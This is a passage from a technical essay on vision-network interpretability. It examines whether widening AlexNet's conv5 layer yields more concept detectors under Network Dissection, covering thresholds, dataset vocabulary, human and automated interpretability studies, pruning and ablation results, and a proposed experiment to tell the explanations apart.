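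A stable order across thresholds would not show that the plateau in the width experiments is independent of the threshold. A wide layer could have more unique detectors than a narrow one at every threshold, even if the plateau appeared at only some of them. The sampling formula from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 equally likely concepts, and a stricter threshold lowers the probability that a unit detects any given concept from 0.42% to 0.10%.

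| Probability per concept | Unique detectors at 256 units | At 768 units | At 2,048 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42% | 66 | 96 | 100 |
| 0.10% | 23 | 54 | 87 |

With the laxer threshold, the count has nearly stopped rising by 768 units, but with the stricter one it is still rising quickly, even though the units and concepts are the same. The AlexNet plateau might therefore appear only at a threshold of 0.04.

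### Concepts that the dataset lacks

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can match a concept that people understand and still score poorly because Broden doesn't include it. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is hard to name and has no label. If most of the units beyond the first 768 respond to unlabeled concepts like this, the layer keeps learning new concepts while the number of unique detectors stays flat. Bau and colleagues don't mention this possibility in either of their two explanations for the plateau.

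Labels that are too coarse would have the same effect. Suppose dogs cover 0.5% of the scored pixels, and a wide layer develops a unit for spaniels, which account for a tenth of the dog pixels. The unit's mask covers all the spaniels, and the rest of it falls on things other than dogs. Its IoU for "dog" is then 0.0005 / 0.0095, or 0.053, and it counts as a dog detector. If spaniels were only a twentieth of the dog pixels, the IoU would be 0.026 and the unit would not count. If the layer already has a dog detector, it gains no unique detector in either case. Ten units for ten breeds would be counted as duplicate dog detectors or not counted.

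Some evidence suggests that the count misses meaningful units. In the human check described earlier, raters confirmed descriptions for about 90 more conv5 units than pass the IoU threshold in what appears to be the same kind of network. Some of the extra units may respond to concepts outside Broden, and others may respond to a Broden concept but cover too little of it to pass the threshold.

On the other hand, the 768-unit layer covered at most 120 of Broden's 1,197 concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that about a quarter of the concepts, or around 300, match at least one unit in ResNet. Broden can evidently register many more concepts than the wide AlexNets contained, so the length of its list alone can't explain their plateau. For the dataset to explain it, AlexNet's extra units would also have to respond mainly to things that Broden doesn't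 label, and neither Bau and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report checking what those units respond to.

### The same units with different labels

Whether a unit counts as a duplicate or a new concept also depends on the images. In the list from Ramaswamy and colleagues, seven units have the label "pool table" when ADE supplies the images and labels. With Pascal, they each have a different label: "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "tvmonitor". Conversely, eleven units have the label "bus" with Pascal but nine different labels with ADE, including "tent", "washer" and "bookcase".

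Ramaswamy and colleagues judged that 60 of the 123 units had very different labels in the two datasets (69 according to their appendix). They concluded that these units were not polysemantic, because only seven of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels.

That conclusion seems too strong. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE images. If dogs fill a tenth of each image they appear in, the highest possible IoU for "dog" is 0.42 with Pascal and 0.10 with ADE. A unit that responds to both dogs and chairs might therefore count as a dog detector with Pascal but not with ADE, simply because ADE has so few dogs. A polysemantic unit can also fall below the threshold for one of its concepts because the others take up most of its mask.

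Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a dataset similar to the network's training data. As a rough measure of similarity, they retrained ResNet18's final layer on each dataset to reproduce the network's original scene predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of images with ADE and 63.7% with Pascal. By this measure, ADE is the better match for a network trained on Places365, and it also gives more distinct labels.

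Broden combines both collections, so it is less one-sided than either. But some units that look like duplicates in a wide AlexNet might count as detectors for separate concepts with a different mixture of images. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only one network, so their results don't show whether changing the dataset affects wide layers more than narrow ones.

The 2020 revision of Network Dissection changed both the vocabulary and the scoring. Its labels come from a segmentation network, a program that assigns a category to each pixel, instead of human annotators. The list grew to 1,825 concepts, mainly because the researchers counted the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object as separate parts. Two units that both counted as car detectors under Broden could now count as "left half of car" and "right half of car", so a wide layer could gain unique detectors even if its units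 did not change.

The new list has objects, parts, materials and colours but no scenes or textures. Scenes and textures make up 27 of the 64 unique concepts detected in the 256-unit AlexNet layer, so the new version cannot give those units the same labels.

The revised method also uses the top 1% of activations and keeps the IoU threshold at 0.04. An unrelated mask can now score up to 0.01, so the threshold is four times the chance level rather than eight. Since the segmentation network labels every image, each score uses the same images, which removes the advantage that textures had. But the labels contain more errors, as the segmentation network's average IoU is 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports detailed results for VGG-16 but does not compare narrow and wide versions of one network.

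An open vocabulary, with each unit described in free text, would remove the limit set by a fixed list of concepts. It would also make unique detectors harder to define, because someone would have to decide whether "dog" and "spaniel" are one concept or two. With finer distinctions, the count would probably keep rising at greater widths.

Labelling several ranges of activation would have a different effect, because each unit could then contribute several concepts. The horse unit from the threshold experiment, for example, might be labelled "horse" at its strongest activations and "brown" at weaker ones. Even a narrow layer would then cover more of the concept list, and it would take less widening to cover the common colours and textures.

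### Do the detectors detect anything?

Some critics doubt that units with an IoU just above 0.04 should be called detectors. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* calls the threshold "surprisingly low" and notes that Bau and colleagues don't justify it. It adds that even the best example units have an IoU of only about 0.3.

The arithmetic gives this objection some support. If a concept and the mask of a unit's strongest activity each cover 0.5% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means that the mask covers only 7.7% of the concept, and the other 92.3% of the mask lies outside it.

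Gale and colleagues tested whether bus detectors respond to images of buses. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus categories, and the 49 units that Network Dissection labels "bus" in VGG-16 and the two versions of GoogLeNet. For each unit they calculated precision, the share of bus images among the 100 images that activated it most. No unit had a precision as high as 0.6. For nine units, none of the 100 images came from a bus category, and one of those nine had the highest IoU for "bus" in its network.

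The units also responded to many images without buses. The better of VGG-16's two top bus units activated on 99% of the bus images and 49% of the others. But those figures count any activation above zero, and Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of activations. The unit's average activation differed more, at 157.6 for bus images and 15.2 for the others.

In the same study, Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above a unit's best threshold can be false alarms. This figure comes from units in AlexNet's fully connected layers, which Network Dissection doesn't label, and it depends heavily on how rare the category is. One such unit responds to monarch butterflies, which appear in 1,241 of 721,536 images. Even if a unit responded to every butterfly image and only a tenth of the others, over 98% of the images that activated it would have no butterfly.

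The same calculation helps reconcile Gale and colleagues with the defenders of the method. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* describes an airplane unit in VGG-16 with an IoU of only 0.09. On ImageNet, a simple cutoff on the unit's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on airplane images and the accuracy on all other images. But only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes, so if the unit is equally accurate on both groups, almost 99% of the images above the cutoff aren't airplanes. The unit carries a lot of information about airplanes but would be a very unreliable way to pick them out.

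Low IoUs are also weaker evidence of poor detection than they seem. The fixed size of the mask limits the IoU to 0.25 for a concept that covers 2% of the pixels, so many concepts cannot reach 0.30. Even the segmentation network, which learned to outline objects from labelled examples, averages an IoU of only 23.4% on those objects. When a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the scored pixels, a unit at the threshold scores at least eight times the chance level. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels at conv5, although they saw only the images that activated each unit most.

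These replies show that the labels are far from random, but not that the units are reliable detectors. For the width experiments, it matters more whether the detectors in wide layers are worse than those in narrow ones. If most of the concepts that AlexNet-GAP-Wide added had IoUs between 0.04 and 0.05, raising the threshold to 0.05 would erase most of the gain. If their IoUs were around 0.10, the gain would be much more robust. The charts of the width experiments show how many units passed the threshold, but not how far above it they scored.

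## Tests that tell the explanations apart

The table shows what should happen as a layer gets wider if only one of the four explanations were true.

| Measure | Less superposition | Duplicates | More chances to match a label | Dataset and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique detectors | Rise until useful features run out | Flat for exact copies, small rise for near-copies | Rise more and more slowly | Rise until few listed concepts are left to match |
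| Share of units that are detectors | Rises at first | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls if the added units respond to unlabelled things |
| Unique detectors among 256 random units | Rise at first | Fall | Stay the same | Fall if the added units respond to unlabelled things |
| Typical IoU | Rises at first | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls if the added detectors barely pass |
| Effect of a larger vocabulary | Higher count, but the plateau remains | Exact copies still share a label, near-copies may not | Higher count, mostly in wide layers | Higher plateau or none |

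The number of unique detectors, the measure Zhou and colleagues preferred, is one of the least useful for choosing between the explanations, because all of them except exact duplication predict that it will rise with width and then grow more slowly.

Comparing layers at equal size separates the explanations much better. Suppose a 768-unit layer consisted of three copies of the 256-unit layer with 64 unique detectors. A random sample of 256 of its units would cover only about 50 concepts, because it would repeat some detectors and miss others.

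The share of units that are detectors is less decisive. The chart's axis suggests that the wide AlexNet had between 300 and 400 detectors in total, which would be 39% to 52% of the wide layer's units, compared with 40% in the narrow layer. The share may therefore have stayed the same or risen moderately.

Average IoU can mislead when it includes only detectors. For example, a layer might have ten detectors with an IoU of 0.10 and ten other units with an IoU of 0.03. If widening the layer raised every score by 0.02, the second group would reach 0.05 and pass the detector threshold. The detectors' average IoU would then fall from 0.10 to 0.085, although every unit had improved. Comparing the best score of every unit, detector or not, is safer.

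The sampling and dataset explanations make similar predictions for a larger vocabulary. Both could also be true, because more units could produce the rise while a short list of concepts produces the plateau.

### Are units easier to understand in wider networks?

If wider layers have less superposition, their units should be easier for people to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people find units in larger networks easier to understand.

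Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These reference images were either photographs or synthetic images that a program had optimized for the unit. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

This test needs no list of concepts. A unit that responds to the corners of rooms can score well even though Broden has no label for it, so a gap in the vocabulary can't hide an improvement. But a layer with two hundred grass units would also score well, because the test scores each unit separately and doesn't measure how many concepts the units cover together.

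The researchers tested 767 units from nine models, and about 30 people judged each unit. They picked a layer at random before picking a unit from it, so the widest layers didn't dominate the sample. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs in the comparison, scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest, although ConvNeXt has 89 million parameters and GoogLeNet has 6.8 million.

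The comparison most relevant to width is between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between any of the models, including these two, but they counted only differences of at least ten percentage points as practically relevant. Scores in their pilot study had a standard deviation of 15 points. With that spread and 84 units per model, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 4.5 points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of three points. Also, the standard WideResNet-50 widens only the inner layers of each block, and the blocks' outputs have the same number of units as in ResNet-50.

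The test can also miss polysemantic units. If a unit responds to both dogs and staircases, but more strongly to dogs, its top images will all show dogs and participants will do well. The researchers made the task harder for two models by choosing the new photographs from less extreme activations. Even at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, participants did much worse, and with synthetic references they were close to guessing. A small difference between wide and narrow networks might therefore appear only at these moderate activations, where the researchers tested ResNet-50 but not WideResNet-50.

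### An automated score for 835 models

Paying people to judge every unit is too expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, gave the same task to a program. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that other researchers had fitted to human judgements. For a new image q, let s⁺(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating references and s⁻(q) its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

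p = σ(α · [(s⁺(q⁺) − s⁻(q⁺)) − (s⁺(q⁻) − s⁻(q⁻))])

where q⁺ is the strongly activating new image, q⁻ is the weakly activating one, σ converts any number to a probability and α sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

Across the units in the human study, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's answers, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimate is possible given the noise in those answers. They also used the program to pick the 42 most and 42 least interpretable of the remaining units in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, and new participants confirmed both predictions.

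Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. In the chart ranking the models, WideResNet-50 seems to come slightly below ResNet-50, the opposite of what the superposition explanation predicts.

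Comparisons within networks were more favourable to width. The researchers sorted layers into five groups by their width relative to other layers in the same network, and the relatively wide layers had higher average scores. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports correlations between relative width and score of 0.83 for convolutional layers, 0.97 for linear layers and 0.41 for batch normalization layers.

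These correlations look stronger than they are, because each comes from only five group averages that differ by a few hundredths. Depth is a more serious problem, because convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, and later layers also tended to score higher, except at the very end of the network. A wide layer may therefore score well because it is late rather than wide. The researchers mention depth as a possible confounder and call the width result a hint. A proper test would widen one layer without changing its position, as Bau and colleagues did with conv5.

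One exploratory comparison bears more directly on superposition. The researchers scored the dictionary entries of two kinds of sparse autoencoder alongside the units of the original layer. Ideally, each entry represents one feature, so the entries should have scored higher if superposition were the main reason units are hard to understand, but there was no systematic difference. The result may again depend on using only the most extreme images.

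The researchers also scored a ResNet-50 after every pass through the training data. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined for the rest of training. They suspect that the network first learns simple features that people easily recognise, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. In the AlexNet trained on Places205, the number of unique detectors rose from 29 to 64 during training. Although the two networks differ in many ways, these results suggest that a layer can detect more concepts while its typical unit becomes harder to understand.

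The two Zimmermann studies therefore make a large improvement per unit unlikely as networks grow, but they don't rule out a small one when a single layer gets wider. They are consistent with AlexNet's gain, which more units alone could explain.

### Does a layer need all its weights?

Tripling the number of units in conv5 also triples the number of weights that feed into it, so the extra concepts might depend on the number of weights rather than the number of units. Pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, can help test which one matters.

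In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They repeated the experiment with three different sets of random starting weights. The number of units never changed, so every pruned network had as many chances to match a concept as the original.

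Pruning might make no difference to interpretability, improve it by removing clutter, or reduce it by forcing the network to compress its concepts. One experiment tested these possibilities by running Network Dissection on 2,048 units in the last group of layers, with an IoU threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.04.

The numbers of total and unique detectors held steady until eight rounds of pruning had left 16.8% of the weights (0.8⁸ = 0.168), then gradually fell with further pruning. Accuracy also matched the original network's down to 16.8% and was about one percentage point lower at 10%. According to the abstract, interpretability declines only after more than 90% of the weights are removed, but in the more detailed description the decline starts after about 83%.

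Object and scene detectors were the most likely to disappear under heavy pruning. The rest of the layer was surprisingly stable, given that the networks had retrained almost from the beginning. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the original detectors were still detectors, and about 70% of those, or a little over half of the originals, still detected the same concept.

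A layer that keeps all its units can evidently keep its concepts with about a sixth of its weights. This makes it less likely that the extra weights in AlexNet-GAP-Wide explain its extra concepts, although the evidence comes from a different architecture. The result doesn't show that the extra units are necessary, because Frankle and Bau never removed any units.

They discuss two things that might happen if someone removed whole filters. The network might have too little capacity left to represent as many concepts. Or, if the filters were never needed, the concepts would survive and a larger share of the remaining units would be detectors. The second outcome would support the duplicate explanation, and the redundancy studies described earlier make it plausible for some wide networks.

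The pruned network could usefully be compared with a narrow network that has the same number of weights. The number of weights between two layers grows with the product of their widths, so a ResNet-50 with 41% of the usual units in every layer would have about 0.41² = 16.8% of the usual weights. Its last group of layers would have about 840 units, compared with 2,048 in the pruned network. If the pruned network covered more concepts, the difference would come from having more units, since both networks would have about the same number of weights. A random sample of 840 units from the pruned network would still be needed to test whether its units were better or only more numerous.

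The choice of which weights to prune can also influence what units respond to. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) used a version of the procedure that resets the remaining weights all the way to their random starting values. It reports that after this reset, before any retraining, some units already responded to simple concepts such as colours. Choosing which weights to remove may therefore have some of the same effects as training, so an untrained control network should be unpruned.

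### Does the network use its detectors?

If a wide layer's extra detectors had no effect on the network's predictions, it would be hard to say they made the representation better. To test whether networks use their units, researchers have set some of them to zero and measured how much accuracy dropped.

In the 256-unit conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on places, unit 115 responds to beds. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4% but made the network much worse at recognising scenes with beds. Removing the five most important units for a category lowered accuracy on that category by 28%, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units had almost no effect.

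*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* describes a similar experiment on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the network's accuracy after the researchers removed different sets of units. Chance accuracy is 50% for ski resorts, where the network only had to tell that category from the rest, and about 0.27% for all 365 categories.

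| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | n/a |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other categories showed a similar effect. Removing the 20 most important units for one category at a time reduced accuracy on that category to 53.0% on average. So the network relies on a different small group of units for each category, and in the ski resort example the units' labels fit the scene. Accidental matches would rarely produce this pattern.

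These results don't show that a network needs single-unit detectors. The researchers chose the 20 units by how much removing them lowered accuracy on the category, not by IoU, so some may not match any concept well. They also didn't retrain the network after removing units. Retraining might have made up for the loss, since in the rotation experiment AlexNet's retrained layers did almost as well without most of its detectors.

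These experiments also provide little evidence about width, because each used a layer of only one width. Removing one unit would be a poor test of usefulness in a wider layer with duplicates. Suppose the network correctly labels a scene as a park, with a score 0.9 higher than the next-best category, and a single grass unit contributes 1.2 to the park score. Without that unit, the network gives the wrong answer. In a wider layer, two copies of the unit might contribute 0.6 each. Removing either one would leave the answer unchanged, so each would seem unnecessary even though removing both would make the answer wrong.

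Researchers should remove all units with the same label together, as well as one at a time. In AlexNet-GAP-Wide they could calculate the effect without running the network again, because removing unit k lowers the score for category c by exactly w_ck · ā_k, the unit's weight for that category times its average activation. If the detectors for newly covered concepts contribute almost nothing to any category, the wide layer covers more concepts without using them. If removing a new lamp detector makes bedrooms harder to recognise, the added concept is useful to the network.

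### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the four explanations by extending a comparison missing from the original experiments, between AlexNets that all have global average pooling. They would train the networks on Places365 with 256, 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 units in conv5. They would keep the other training settings the same, but train each network until its number of unique detectors stopped changing.

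Training five networks at each width, with different random starting weights, would require 25 networks. If concept counts at the same width have a standard deviation of four, as in the earlier example of random draws, the difference between two five-network averages has a standard error of 4 × √(2/5) ≈ 2.5. This test would probably detect a real increase of much more than five concepts between 768 and 2,048 units.

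For each network, the researchers would publish every unit's label and IoU. They would count unique detectors in the whole layer and in random groups of 256 units. They would then repeat both counts after rotating the layer, and again for an untrained network of the same width. Suppose the trained layers detect 64 concepts at 256 units and 110 at 2,048, while the same layers after rotation detect 13 and 30. Matches by arbitrary units could then account for up to 17 of the 46 added concepts.

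The second vocabulary could be the 2020 list, used with the newer scoring program. To match that list, the comparison should leave out Broden's scenes and textures and merge the list's separate labels for the halves of an object. A longer list will tend to raise the count at every width, so the test is whether the count keeps rising beyond 768 units. If it levels off with Broden but keeps rising with the longer list, the original plateau came largely from the vocabulary. If the plateau disappears at an IoU threshold of 0.06 or 0.08, that would suggest the threshold caused it instead.

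Finally, the researchers would learn a combination of units for each concept, as Fong and Vedaldi did, and score it on held-out images. If combinations find the same concepts equally well at every width while single units improve, widening has moved existing concepts onto single units. This could be because the wide layers have less superposition, or just because their features are better aligned with the units. An estimate of the number of effective features, like the one Bereska and colleagues developed, could distinguish the two, since the number of features per unit should fall only if superposition does. If combinations also find more concepts in the wide layers, those layers have probably learned new concepts.

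The random groups of 256 units would show how much of the gain comes from better units. If they cover an average of 64 concepts at every width and the typical IoU doesn't change, more chances to match a label are enough to explain the gain. An average near 50 would favour the duplicate explanation, especially if units with the same label also have nearly identical activation maps. If the average and the typical IoU both rise, the units have become more selective.

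The answer could easily differ between the two halves of the curve. For example, a random group of units from the 768-unit layer might cover 70 of the full layer's 110 concepts, while a group from the 2,048-unit layer might cover 55. Of the 46 concepts gained by widening to 768 units, six would come from better units and 40 from having more of them. The drop to 55 would suggest that most of the units added after 768 were duplicates or matched nothing on the list, and the share of units that are detectors would show which.
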